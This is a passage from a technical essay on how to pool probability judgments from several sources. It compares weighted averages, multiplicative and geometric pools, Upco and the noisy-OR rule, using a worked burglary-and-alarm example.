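Satopää's two experts can never get a negative weight, because their covariance is the variance of the information they share, which cannot exceed the variance of everything either expert knows. A negative weight requires a source that raises the probability of the event only through its association with the other source, and lowers it once the other source is known. Suppose rioters sometimes cut the power, and the alarm is old and occasionally rings for no reason. It rings with probability 0.9 if there is only a burglary, 0.8 if there is a burglary and a riot,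 0 if there is only a riot, and 0.1 if there is neither. Burglaries and riots are as strongly dependent as before.

The base rate is now 0.17. News of a riot alone raises the probability of the alarm to 0.72, because a riot usually means a burglary. News of a burglary alone raises it to 0.81. But for someone who already knows about the burglary, news of a riot lowers the probability from 0.81 to 0.80. The exact weights are 1.125 on burglary and −0.164 on riot:

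0.17 + 1.125 × (0.81 − 0.17) − 0.164 × (0.72 − 0.17) = 0.80

Negative weights also arise when people combine forecasts of a quantity, such as next year's inflation. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the subject, traces the standard method to Bates and Granger in 1969, who chose weights to minimise the variance of the combined error. These weights sum to one, because the forecasts are unbiased and the method uses no base rate. For two forecasts with error variances s₁² and s₂² and error covariance k, the weight on the second is

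(s₁² − k) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2k)

Suppose the errors have standard deviations of 1 and 2 and a correlation of 0.8. The covariance is then 1.6, and the weights are 4/3 on the better forecast and −1/3 on the worse one. If the better forecast is 10 and the worse one is 13, the combination is 9. This is below both forecasts because they tend to err in the same direction, and the worse one errs by more. If the worse forecast is well above the better one, both are probably too high.

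The combined error has a variance of 0.8, compared with 1 for the better forecast alone. But this gain depends on knowing the correlation. If the correlation is really 0.5, the worse forecast should get no weight, and giving it a weight of −1/3 raises the error variance to 1.33.

Many forecasters therefore forbid negative weights. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) cites a result by Jagannathan and Ma showing that this is equivalent to shrinking some of the estimated variances and covariances and then choosing weights freely. In the example, forbidding negative weights puts all the weight on the better forecast. Choosing weights freely would give the same result if the covariance were 1.0 instead of 1.6 and the worse forecast's error variance were 2.8 instead of 4. The constraint helps if the high correlation is partly an accident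 of a small sample, but it does harm if the correlation is real.

In *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, Winkler (1981) studied the same problem for whole probability distributions. The model is tractable when the errors are normal, and Winkler found that the combined distribution is quite sensitive to the degree of dependence. For example, if two unbiased forecasts each have an error variance of 4, their average has an error variance of 2 if the errors are independent and 3.6 if their correlation is 0.8. The average is the best estimate in both cases, but someone who assumed independence when the correlation was 0.8 would be far too confident in it.

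### Dagum and Galper's prescription

Dagum and Galper base a rule for building networks on intercausal dependence. If every pair of predictors is dependent, they consider the simple average justified. Otherwise, the modeller finds the largest group of predictors in which every pair is dependent. Each member of that group gets its own term in the average, and that term also includes every predictor independent of the member.

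Suppose the alarm's causes are burglary, riot and power cut, and only burglary and riot are dependent. The largest group is then burglary and riot, and the formula becomes

P(alarm | all three) = α P(alarm | burglary, power cut) + (1 − α) P(alarm | riot, power cut)

The power cut appears in both terms, so it can interact freely with either of the other two causes. The rule averages only between burglary and riot, where dependence makes averaging less harmful. If all the predictors are independent, the largest group has one member, whose term includes every predictor, so the rule correctly reduces to the full table.

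The prescription is right in direction, but it considers only whether the causes are dependent, not how strongly. Dagum and Galper say that strong dependence reduces the confidence gained from seeing both causes, yet even weak dependence is enough to draw a line between them. In the earlier table, raising P(burglary | riot) from 0.1 to 0.3 makes the causes dependent but raises the average only from 0.675 to 0.725, still far from 0.9. Even when P(burglary | riot) is 0.5, the mean squared error over all nights is 0.009, about half of what it was under independence.

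Negative dependence makes the required total weight higher than it is for independent causes. Suppose heavy policing during riots lowers P(burglary | riot) to 0.02. The causes are then dependent, so the prescription is to average. But the average when both occur is only 0.655, and the weights would have to sum to 1.47.

The rule also does not specify which group to pick when several tie for the largest, and the choice can change the model. Suppose there are four causes, A, B, C and D, and the only dependent pairs are A and B, B and C, and C and D. If the modeller picks B and C as the largest group, one term covers B and D and the other covers C and A. A and D are independent but never appear in the same term, so the model simply adds their effects. If the modeller picks A and B instead, one term covers A, C and D and the other covers B and D, so every independent pair appears together in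 at least one term.

A better version would put predictors in separate terms only where their positive correlation is strong enough for the average to be nearly right, and keep weakly dependent predictors in the same term. It would need larger tables, and the modeller would have to estimate how strong each dependence is.

### Estimating the dependence

*Optimal Linear Opinion Pools* (DeGroot and Mortera, 1991) derives the best linear weights under squared error for people who share a prior but have seen different data, including data that are not conditionally independent. Satopää and colleagues note that this result needs only the pairwise distributions of the forecasts given the truth. This is because expanding a squared weighted sum produces terms with at most two forecasts each. However, ten sources still have 45 pairs, and the joint probability can depend on patterns among three or more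 sources that do not appear in any pair.

A forecaster with a long record of forecasts and outcomes can estimate the correlations directly. A single event has no such record, so Satopää and colleagues use only the forecasts themselves. Their model treats information as a pool from which every forecaster draws the same amount, and λ is the fraction of that amount that any two forecasters share. The factor n / (1 + (n − 1)λ) appears in their formula too. They can estimate λ and the amount of information per forecaster because well-informed forecasters tend to give probabilities further from 1/2, and forecasters who share much information tend to give similar probabilities. The estimates rely heavily on the assumption that all forecasters are alike, since close agreement could also be a coincidence.

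Satopää and colleagues' model also explains why very good forecasters are rarely independent. Two people who each have 90% of all the relevant information must share at least 80% of it, which is 8/9 of what each knows. Satopää and colleagues use this to interpret results from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament team that selected its top 1% of forecasters as "super-forecasters". The average forecast of a team of super-forecasters often needed little or no adjustment away from 1/2, and they attribute this to the members knowing a great deal and working together.

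Another option is to ask people how strong the dependence is. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) found in experiments that correlations people stated directly varied less than those inferred from other kinds of questions. Experience with the variables and training in the method both helped somewhat, and averaging the answers from several methods could also help.

How the dependence arose also matters. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) studies experts who talk to one another before they report, as professional forecasters often do. Suppose two experts start with independent, equally informative evidence whose effects add, and each then moves a quarter of the way towards the other's probability. Their reports now have a correlation of 0.6, for which the formula gives a total weight of 1.25. But the right total is still 2, because the two moves cancel and leave the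 sum of the experts' departures from the base rate unchanged. The formula fails because it assumes calibrated sources, and compromising has made these reports too moderate. If the experts had explained their evidence to each other instead, both would report the joint probability, and the right total would be 1.

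## Multiplying odds instead of averaging probabilities

Two heads from separate flips take the odds that a coin favours heads from 1 to 2 and then to 4. The same calculation works for any yes/no event whose sources are conditionally independent. For two reports, Bayes' rule is

odds given both reports = base-rate odds × P(both reports | event) / P(both reports | no event)

Conditional independence splits the fraction into one likelihood ratio per source. Each likelihood ratio is the odds given that source alone, divided by the base-rate odds. If o₀ stands for the base-rate odds, and o₁ and o₂ for the odds given each source alone, then

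odds given both reports = o₀ × (o₁ / o₀) × (o₂ / o₀) = o₁o₂ / o₀

The multiplicative pool multiplies the odds from all n sources and divides the product by o₀ⁿ⁻¹, where o₀ is the base-rate odds. The division is needed because each source's odds already include the base rate, which should count only once. Two heads give (2 × 2) / 1 = 4, or a probability of 4/5. A head and a tail give (2 × 1/2) / 1 = 1, which returns the probability to 1/2.

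There are no weights to choose. If both sources raise the probability above the base rate, the pooled probability is higher than either source's own. If one raises it and the other lowers it, the pooled probability lies between the two.

Geologists use such rules to combine well samples and seismic surveys when judging, for example, what type of rock lies at a given spot. *Probability Aggregation Methods in Geoscience* (Allard, Comunian and Renard, 2012) reviews these rules and attributes one derivation of the multiplicative pool to Journel (2002), who took as an axiom that a source multiplies the odds by the same factor whether or not we already know the other source's evidence. Stating the assumption this way makes it easy to check, and we will see that the alarm violates it.

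### Upco and its hidden base rate

Upco, the rule that Easwaran and colleagues propose for people who learn each other's probabilities, multiplies the odds and leaves out the division. If the two probabilities are p and q, the result is

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

The rule of multiplying odds goes back at least to an 1857 article by Boole on testimony. Christensen's two doctors, who are 97% and 96% confident, have odds of about 32.3 and 24. These multiply to about 776, which is a probability of 99.9%. By the same rule, two friends who are each 60% sure that Montevideo is the capital of Uruguay should become 69% sure.

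Easwaran and colleagues derive Upco by assuming that the chance of a colleague reporting q is proportional to q if the event occurs and to 1 − q if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio of the report is then q / (1 − q), which is the colleague's own odds. But for a calibrated source, the likelihood ratio is those odds divided by the base-rate odds. The two ratios are equal only if the base-rate odds are 1, so Upco is the multiplicative pool with a base rate of one half.

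Upco can give far too high a probability when people share background knowledge. Suppose three friends in Southern California each put the chance of sun on Saturday at 80%, because 80% of days there are sunny. None of them has seen a forecast. Upco multiplies their odds, 4 × 4 × 4, to get 64, or a probability of 98.5%. Dividing twice by the base-rate odds of 4 gives 80% again. Easwaran and colleagues recommend this correction for people who share background knowledge, following Dietrich's 2010 work.

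When the base rate is one half and all the sources are equally reliable, the pooled probability depends only on how many more sources favor one side than the other. If jurors are each 80% reliable and make their errors independently, a unanimous vote by ten jurors is as strong as a vote of 1,010 to 1,000. Easwaran and colleagues accept this result, though they expect many people to find the unanimous jury more convincing. That reaction makes some sense, because about 1,600 of 2,010 such jurors should vote the same way, so a nearly even split suggests that the assumptions are wrong.

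### Weights and maximum entropy

Allard and colleagues also set out a weighted version, published by Bordley in 1982:

pooled odds = o₀ × (o₁ / o₀)^w₁ × (o₂ / o₀)^w₂

In logarithms, this rule takes the difference between each source's log-odds and the base-rate log-odds, multiplies it by the source's weight, and adds the results. If both weights are 1, the rule is the multiplicative pool. If the weights sum to 1, o₀ cancels and the rule is a geometric pool. The previous section's formula for equally correlated evidence is also a special case, in which each of n sources has weight 1 / (1 + (n − 1)c).

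The log-linear pool extends this to events with any number of outcomes. It makes the probability of each outcome proportional to

(base rate)^(1 − W) × (first source)^w₁ × (second source)^w₂

where W is the total weight, w₁ + w₂. For a yes/no event, this is Bordley's formula. With three or more outcomes, it is no longer the same to multiply the odds of each outcome separately and rescale the results to sum to one. Allard and colleagues give an example with three outcomes, which we can think of as types of rock. Both weights are 1:

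| | Sandstone | Shale | Limestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| First source | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Second source | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Pool, multiplying probabilities | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| Pool, multiplying odds and rescaling | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.54 |

If the sources are conditionally independent, multiplying probabilities gives the exact answer. Neither source puts limestone above 0.33, but it comes out most likely because both put it well above its base rate of 0.10. Upco would treat the first source's equal probabilities as uninformative and repeat the second source's probabilities, with sandstone at 0.60.

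Allard and colleagues show that the pool with weights of 1 also follows from the principle of maximum entropy. Entropy measures the uncertainty in a probability distribution. The principle is to choose the distribution with the most entropy among those that fit what we know, so that we assume nothing more. Here we know the base rate and how each source relates to the event, but not how the sources relate to each other.

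The total uncertainty about the event and both reports is the uncertainty about the event plus the uncertainty that remains about the reports once we know whether the event occurred. The base rate fixes the first term. The second term can't exceed the sum of the remaining uncertainties about each report, and it equals that sum only when the reports are conditionally independent. Maximizing entropy therefore makes the reports conditionally independent, which gives the multiplicative pool.

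### A geometric pool is still an average

Multiplying odds is not enough to produce synergy. For a yes/no event, a geometric pool averages the sources' log-odds, so the pooled probability always lies between the lowest and highest source probabilities. With equal weights, it combines 0.81 and 0.54 into 0.69, slightly above their ordinary average of 0.675, and no choice of weights can raise it above 0.81. The same limit applies to the products of probabilities that Dagum and Galper suggest for synergy, if the exponents are non-negative and sum to one.

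If the weights are non-negative and sum to one or less, the pooled log-odds are a weighted average of the sources' log-odds and the base rate's. They therefore can't be further from the base rate's log-odds than those of the more extreme source. When two sources both raise the probability, the pooled probability can exceed both only if the weights sum to more than one.

With three or more outcomes, however, a geometric pool can go beyond its sources even though its weights sum to one. Suppose there are three suspects in a burglary, with initial probabilities of 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375. One detective clears the third suspect and another clears the second. Their probabilities are then

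first detective: 0.4, 0.6, 0

second detective: 0.4, 0, 0.6

The equal-weight average gives the three suspects probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The geometric pool multiplies the two detectives' probabilities for each suspect and takes the square root, which gives 0.4, 0 and 0, then rescales these to 1, 0 and 0. This is correct, because the two detectives together have cleared everyone but the first suspect.

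Baccelli and Stewart prove that this works in general if people start from the same probabilities, learn facts that rule out some possibilities, and report a probability for every possibility. Learning such a fact sets some probabilities to zero and multiplies all the others by the same constant. In the geometric pool, every possibility that anyone has ruled out gets probability zero. The rest keep their original proportions, because the exponents on the shared starting probabilities sum to one. These are the probabilities Bayes' rule would give someone who had learned all the facts.

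The synergy here comes from the detail in the reports. If each detective reported only the probability that the first suspect is guilty, both would say 0.4, and the geometric pool would also be 0.4.

Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, argue that the theorem gives the rule only limited support, because other rules pass the same test. One of them multiplies the two probabilities of each outcome, divides by their sum and rescales, and it also makes the first suspect's guilt certain. A more practical objection is that a complete list of probabilities already reveals the evidence. Anyone who sees that the first detective gave the third suspect a probability of zero knows that this suspect has been ruled out, and it would be easier to ask the detective directly.

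They then consider reports without such zeros. Suppose two people each start by thinking that a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses, and the other sees 30 heads in a different 100. Each reports a full distribution for the chance of heads. The ordinary average of the two distributions has two peaks, near 0.7 and 0.3, although the combined record of 100 heads in 200 tosses points to 0.5. The geometric pool has a single peak at 0.5, but it is too wide, because it is the distribution someone would have after seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses rather than 100 in 200.

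If b is the chance of heads, the two distributions are proportional to b⁷⁰(1 − b)³⁰ and b³⁰(1 − b)⁷⁰. Their product is b¹⁰⁰(1 − b)¹⁰⁰, which is correct for the full 200 tosses. The geometric pool takes the square root of this product, which halves every exponent and so discards half the data. Its standard deviation is 0.049, when it should be 0.035. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, build on Dietrich's similar result that, for opinions about chances, Upco in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own.

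Geometric pooling can give the same result as averaging. In this example, the two people put the probability of heads on the next toss at 0.696 and 0.304, and the geometric pool of their distributions gives 0.5, the plain average. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that the results match whenever the samples are the same size and the shared starting distribution is a beta distribution.

### The two alarms

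Burglary and riot are not conditionally independent, so the multiplicative pool is only an approximation for the alarm. For the version with independent causes, the results are:

| Case | True probability | Equal-weight average | Upco | Multiplicative pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary and riot | 0.9 | 0.675 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Burglary only | 0.8 | 0.445 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Riot only | 0.5 | 0.295 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
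| Neither | 0 | 0.065 | 0.005 | 0.03 |
| Mean squared error over all nights | | 0.019 | 0.043 | 0.005 |

The multiplicative pool is the most accurate of the three overall, but its estimate is too high when both causes are present. On its own, news of a riot multiplies the odds of the alarm by 8. If a burglary is already known, the same news multiplies them by only 2.1, because the burglary would probably have set off the alarm anyway. The pool uses the factor of 8 in both cases. For independent causes like these, the exact calculation instead multiplies the chances that each cause fails to set off the alarm.

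In the first row, Upco's 0.83 is about as close to the true 0.9 as the multiplicative pool's 0.97, but only by luck. Upco treats the base rate as 0.5 when it is really 0.126, which lowers its answer and turns an overstatement into an understatement of about the same size. In the two cases with a single cause, Upco is far too low, and its mean squared error is more than twice that of the ordinary average.

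No fixed weights give the true probability in every case. With equal weights on the log-odds scale, the total weight would have to be 1.5 when both causes are present, 2.3 with only a burglary and 3.6 with only a riot. When neither cause is present, no finite weight is enough, because the true probability is 0 and each source alone gives a probability above 0. Allard and colleagues note that the log-linear formula is always exact if the weights may differ for every outcome and every combination of reports, but finding those weights requires the joint probabilities, as it does for a weighted average.

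The maximum-entropy argument does not help either. The distribution it selects has a burglary and a riot on the same night 3.6% of the time, although we know that they coincide on only 1% of nights. If we add this fact as a further constraint, the distribution with the most entropy gives the alarm a 0.9997 probability of ringing when both causes are present, which is further from 0.9 than before. The principle does not take into account how alarms work. In the most uncertain distribution that fits the figures, the alarm sometimes rings for no reason and almost never fails when both causes are present.

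When the causes are dependent, and each has probability 0.9 if the other occurs, the multiplicative pool greatly overestimates the probability of the alarm when both occur. It gives odds of 479, a probability of 0.998, while the true probability is still 0.9. This implies a silent alarm on one such night in 480, but the alarm is silent on one in ten. The pool is wrong because it counts the burglary twice, once from each source. News of a riot now multiplies the odds of the alarm by 59, mostly because a riot usually means a burglary. Once we know of the burglary, the riot multiplies the odds by only 1.1.

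The ranking of the rules also changes. The multiplicative pool's mean squared error over all nights is 0.0030, compared with 0.0014 for the equal-weight average. Each rule has the lower error in the version of the alarm closer to its own assumption, although neither assumption holds in either version.

### Zeros

If a source with a positive weight gives the event a probability of 0, the product is also 0, as long as the other sources all give probabilities below 1. If one of them gives a probability of 1, the product is undefined. An average is less sensitive to a single 0. For example, 0 and 0.9 average to 0.45.

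Critics of geometric pooling have long considered this veto a defect, but Baccelli and Stewart defend it for sources that have learned true facts. The detective who cleared the third suspect has learned a fact that no amount of suspicion from the others should outweigh.

Whether the defence applies depends on where the zero came from. A forecaster who rounds 0.4% down to 0 has not ruled anything out, but the product treats the report as proof. Allard and colleagues suggest keeping all probabilities within limits such as 0.001 and 0.999. This avoids undefined results and replaces the veto with strong evidence that other sources can outweigh. From a base rate of one half, four conditionally independent sources at 0.9 are needed to outweigh one at 0.001.

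### How to divide up the outcomes

Easwaran and colleagues use a birthday example to show that Upco's result depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Suppose you have no idea when Bob's birthday is, and Alice is sure that it is 8 or 9 April but can't say which. If you apply Upco to all 365 days, you assign 1/2 to each of Alice's two dates, as you should. If you apply it only to whether the birthday is 8 April, you combine your 1/365 with Alice's 1/2 and stay at 1/365.

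This happens because Upco implicitly uses a base rate of 1/2 when there are two outcomes, which makes Alice's report of 1/2 appear to contain no information. With the correct base rate of 1/365, the result for 8 April is 1/2 under either division.

But the base rate does not explain every such case. Take three equally likely outcomes, and two people who both give the second outcome a probability of 1/3. For the yes/no question of whether the second outcome occurs, the multiplicative pool is also 1/3. With all three outcomes, the result depends on the rest of the two reports:

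| First person | Second person | Pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 0.64, 0.29, 0.07 |

In the first row, the second outcome gains as a compromise because the two people disagree about the others. In the second row, they agree on the first outcome, which gains at the expense of the others. Easwaran and colleagues think a good rule should behave like this. If two people independently watch a three-horse race, see strong signs that horse B beat horse C, and each give horse A a 1/3 chance of having won, their agreement about B should lower A's probability. Under Upco it falls to about 0.2.

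The more detailed division is not always better, though. In another of their examples, a coin comes from an urn that contains fair coins and coins that land heads two times in three. Two people have independent evidence about which kind it is, and both put the probability of heads on the next toss at 0.6. Applying Upco to heads and tails gives 0.69, which cannot be right, because no coin in the urn has a chance of heads above 0.67. Dividing the outcomes further, by kind of coin and result of the toss, gives a worse answer, 0.71.

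The two people know something about the kind of coin, but nothing else about the toss. Each must be 60% sure that the coin is biased, since 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.6. Applying Upco to the kind of coin raises this to 69%, and the probability of heads to 0.615. (The paper gives 0.63, but its own figures yield 0.615.) So we should multiply over whichever outcomes make the reports conditionally independent. Here the reports are independent given the kind of coin, but not given only the result of the toss.

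Multiplying over combined outcomes also preserves independence, which the linear pool can lose. In an earlier example, one expert gives each of two independent events a probability of 0.9, another gives each of them 0.1, and averaging makes the events dependent. Under Upco, the products for the four combinations are all 0.0081, so each combination gets a probability of 1/4 and the events stay independent. Easwaran and colleagues prove that Upco always preserves independence when both people consider two whole sets of outcomes independent and we apply it to all the combinations.

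### The order of updating

Three people assign an event probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. If the first person averages their probability with the second person's, and then averages the result with the third's, they get 0.6. If they average with the third person before the second, they get 0.525. Upco gives 0.63 in either order because it multiplies the odds, and the order of multiplication does not change the product.

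This advantage disappears if the others have already talked to each other. Suppose the first person is at 0.8 and the other two are both at 0.6. Under Upco's assumptions, the right answer is 0.9. But if the other two combine their opinions first, both move to 0.69, and the first person then reaches 0.95 by combining with both, because each original opinion of 0.6 has entered the product twice. Giving the two new reports an exponent of 1/2 each brings the answer back to 0.9.

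With averaging, it matters whether evidence arrives before or after pooling. Suppose one person thinks a coin has a 1/3 chance of heads on each of two flips, and another thinks 2/3. Both consider the flips independent. If they learn that the first flip landed heads and then average their probabilities of heads on the second, they get 1/2. If they instead average their joint probabilities for the two flips before learning the first result, the flips become slightly dependent in the pooled distribution, and learning that the first landed heads raises the probability of heads on the second from 1/2 to 5/9.

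Geometric pooling passes this test for evidence that everyone receives. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that it does so even when people start from different probabilities. If each person updates on their own facts and the group then pools, the result is the same as if the group had pooled its starting probabilities and then updated on all the facts. Pettigrew and Weisberg add that this may not be what you want, because a geometric pool includes people's prior opinions as well as their evidence, and you might trust a colleague's evidence but not their prior opinions.

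The earlier coin example shows what the test misses. Two people have each seen a different flip land heads, so each has odds of 2. Then they both watch a third flip land heads. With three heads, the correct odds are 8.

| Rule | Pool, then update on the shared flip | Update on the shared flip, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric pool, equal weights | 2 × 2 = 4 | √(4 × 4) = 4 |
| Upco | 4 × 2 = 8 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
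| Multiplicative pool | 4 × 2 = 8 | 4 × 4 / 2 = 8 |

The geometric pool gives the same wrong answer whether pooling or updating comes first. Upco is right only if pooling comes first, because otherwise it counts the shared flip twice. The multiplicative pool is right in either order, as long as the base rate is also updated on the shared flip, which raises it to odds of 2. For the order not to matter, it is therefore enough that all the weights, including the base rate's, sum to one, so the sources' weights need not sum to one on their own.

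### Private and shared information

Dietrich and List think the choice between geometric and multiplicative pooling depends on what people know. They recommend geometric pooling when people have the same information and differ only in how they interpret it, and multiplicative pooling when each person has private information in addition to some shared background.

For the private case, Dietrich and List replace the test of shared evidence with another. If one person learns something before pooling, the result should be the same as if the whole group learned it afterwards. Suppose only the first person sees the third flip land heads, which takes that person's odds to 4 while the other's stay at 2. The multiplicative pool gives 4 × 2 = 8, the same as if both had pooled first and then learned of the flip. A geometric pool gives √8, or about 2.8, if the first person learns of the flip before pooling,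 but 4 if both learn of it afterwards. Dietrich and List prove that only multiplicative rules pass this test. They build up any set of reports one person at a time. Each report is equivalent to evidence that turns equal probabilities into that report, and under the test this evidence must change the group's probabilities by the same factor.

The test alone does not determine the base rate, because the product would still pass if it were multiplied by any fixed set of probabilities. Dietrich and List determine the base rate by requiring that people with no private information leave their shared starting probabilities unchanged. For n people, this means dividing the product by the base rate n − 1 times. If people start from different probabilities, Dietrich and List suggest pooling those probabilities geometrically. Suppose one person starts at odds of 1 and another at odds of 4, and each privately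 learns something that doubles those odds. The group's starting odds are √(1 × 4) = 2, and doubling them twice gives 8.

Their distinction seems too sharp, because people with the same information can still make independent mistakes. Two diners who each work out their share of a restaurant bill see the same total. If both are fairly confident that the answer is $43, comparing answers should make each more confident, since separate arithmetic errors would rarely lead to the same wrong number. Easwaran and colleagues conclude that Upco is appropriate here even though the diners have no private evidence.

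They also describe an intermediate case in which two meteorologists study the same data. Each is 75% sure the data support a 60% chance of rain and 25% sure they support 40%, so both report 55%. If their errors in reading the data are independent, their agreement makes them 90% sure of the first reading and raises the chance of rain to 58%. Multiplying the odds of rain directly would give 60%, and with more meteorologists who agree, the result would go well above that, although nobody thinks the data support more than 60%.

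Mulligan argues that dependence makes Upco useless in practice, because people who form opinions on the same question almost always have something in common. Philosophers share their training, jurors hear the same evidence, and weather forecasters look at the same radar. In the earlier horseplayer example, Upco gives 0.94 no matter which of the other two players reports.

This objection is serious for Upco but less so for the multiplicative pool, which can treat whatever people share as part of the base rate. If two players judged the horse by its looks, saw the same things and are both at 0.8, their shared evidence alone puts the odds at 4. The pool is then 4 × 4 / 4 = 4, so they stay at 0.8. For the player with the mathematical system, the base rate is the horse's chance before anyone has studied it. Mulligan says that a horse with a 0.3 chance of winning counts as a heavy favourite. Even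 with a base rate that high, the pool would be 0.97, above Upco's 0.94.

But we can divide out the shared evidence only if we know how strong it was. If we know only that two sources share about half their evidence, we have to lower the exponents instead. As with the bent coin in the previous section, the result is then right on average but can be too high or too low in a particular case.

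## Independent causes of one event: the noisy-OR rule

When there are both a burglary and a riot, multiplying odds puts the alarm at 0.97, which is too high because the burglary would probably have set it off anyway. The noisy-OR model allows for this by describing how the causes work. Each cause that is present makes its own attempt to produce the event. The attempt succeeds with a fixed probability, called the cause's strength here, and whether one attempt succeeds has no bearing on the others. The event fails to happen only if every attempt fails:

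P(no event) = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × …

The product has one factor for each cause present, and s₁, s₂, … are the strengths of the causes. *A Generalization of the Noisy-Or Model* (2013) describes each cause as sending a signal down a line that may break, and the event occurs if any signal gets through. If no line ever breaks, the rule is the ordinary logical "or". *Multiplicative Factorization of Noisy-Max* (Takikawa, 2013) traces the model to Good in 1961 and mentions its use in QMR-DT, a large medical network that links diseases to symptoms.

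The alarm table is a noisy-OR with strengths of 0.8 for burglary and 0.5 for riot. The alarm stays silent with probability 0.2 after only a burglary, 0.5 after only a riot, 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 after both, and 1 after neither.

### Causes nobody listed

Most events can also happen for reasons that are not in the model. A leak term covers these by acting as one more cause that is always present, so it multiplies the product by (1 − leak). If power surges set off the alarm on 5% of nights, the probability of silence after a burglary and a riot falls from 0.1 to 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095.

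Henrion (2013), in *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, gives a possible use for a leak, from a network built with a plant pathologist to diagnose root disorders in apple trees. Growth late in the season makes a tree more vulnerable to cold, and late pruning, late fertilising or a warm autumn can cause it. The expert gave a probability for each of the eight combinations of these causes, but Henrion shows that a noisy-OR with a leak would have produced nearly the same table from four of them. The four include 0.1 with none of the causes, 0.6 after a warm autumn only and 0.8 after late pruning only. The last two figures already include the leak, so multiplying the chances of no growth counts it twice, and one division removes the extra copy:

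P(no late growth | warm autumn and late pruning) = 0.4 × 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.09

That makes late growth 91% likely. The expert, asked directly, had said 90%.

Drużdżel's lecture slides, *"Canonical" Models*, contrast Henrion's way of asking for the strengths with that of Díez, who asks how likely the effect is when the unlisted causes are absent too. For the warm autumn, Díez's figure would be 1 − 0.4/0.9 = 0.56 instead of 0.6. The two versions are mathematically equivalent, but the table will be wrong if the expert answers one question and the modeller uses the formula for the other.

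The leak can also include a specific unobserved cause, as long as it is independent of the listed ones. This is why, as Druzdzel and Henrion show, an unobserved third cause cannot reverse explaining away in a noisy-OR the way it did in their earlier example.

### Pooling the chances of non-occurrence

A forecaster who has only the single-source probabilities does not know the strengths, but can still recover the joint probability if the causes are independent. Without news of a burglary, the chance that burglary fails to set off the alarm is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92, because there may not be one. For riot the figure is 0.95. Then

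P(no alarm) = 0.92 × 0.95 = 0.874

P(no alarm | burglary) = 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19

P(no alarm | riot) = 0.92 × 0.5 = 0.46

Multiplying the last two lines gives the 0.2 × 0.5 that we want, together with an unwanted 0.92 × 0.95. But that is the first line, so we can divide by it:

P(no event | both) = P(no event | first) × P(no event | second) / P(no event)

For the alarm, 0.19 × 0.46 / 0.874 = 0.1, so the joint probability is exactly 0.9. The rule is also exact for the other three cases. It still holds with a leak, because the leak's factor appears twice in the numerator and once in the denominator, which leaves the one factor needed. With n sources, we divide by P(no event)ⁿ⁻¹.

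The right rule for these causes therefore multiplies probabilities of non-occurrence, not odds. News of a riot multiplies the probability that the alarm stays silent by 0.53, taking it from 0.874 to 0.46 if we don't know of a burglary and from 0.19 to 0.1 if we do. The factor by which the news multiplies the odds of the alarm differs between the two cases.

The rule also works when a source is only evidence of a cause. Suppose a third-hand report raises the probability of a burglary only to 0.5. The alarm then stays silent with probability 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. If we also learn for certain of a riot, the rule gives a probability of silence of 0.57 × 0.46 / 0.874 = 0.3, which matches a direct calculation, 0.6 × 0.5. Dagum and Galper wanted to give such a report less weight in the average. The noisy-OR rule gives it less influence without any weights, because its single-source probability is closer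 to the base rate.

Bayes' rule shows what the product requires in general. For any two sources,

P(no event | both) = P(both | no event) × P(no event) / P(both)

If the sources are independent, the denominator splits into two factors. If they are also independent given that the event did not occur, the first term of the numerator also splits into two factors, and rearranging gives the product rule. Agosta identified this conditional independence in the noisy-OR.

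The single-source probabilities alone cannot confirm that a noisy-OR is right. The product rule would also give 0.9 for the earlier variant of the alarm, which is certain to ring when a burglary and a riot both occur.

### Dependent causes

With the dependent causes from earlier, where a burglary and a riot each have probability 0.9 if the other occurs, the rule gives

0.11 × 0.14 / 0.906 = 0.017

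or a 0.983 probability of ringing, when the right answer is still 0.9. The alarm itself has not changed, and anyone who knows its strengths can still calculate 1 − 0.2 × 0.5. As with the multiplicative pool, the error comes from counting the same cause twice, since news of either one already suggests the other.

The result is worse on a night with neither cause. The absence of a burglary makes a riot less likely, so the rule double counts evidence. It gives a probability of 1.09 that the alarm stays silent, and therefore −0.09 that it sounds. Such nights make up 89% of the total, so the rule's mean squared error is 0.0088, compared with 0.0014 for the equal-weight average. Replacing negative results with zero reduces the rule's error to 0.0019.

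A forecaster who knows how strong the dependence is can correct the product exactly. Burglary and riot coincide 9 times as often as they would if they were independent, and this ratio rises to 53 among nights when the alarm is silent. Multiplying 0.017 by 53/9 gives 0.1 again.

### Causes that need or block each other

According to Drużdżel, using a noisy-OR requires that each cause can produce the effect without the others, that the mechanisms are independent, and that any unlisted causes are independent of the listed ones.

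Combustion fails the first condition. Flammable material alone never burns and neither does a spark, so both strengths are zero, and a noisy-OR without a leak would give zero for the two together. The noisy-AND is the model for this case. Every requirement has to work for the event to occur, and a missing requirement never works. It is a noisy-OR with everything negated, since the event fails if any requirement fails. The pooling rule for independent requirements is negated in the same way:

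P(event | both) = P(event | first) × P(event | second) / P(event)

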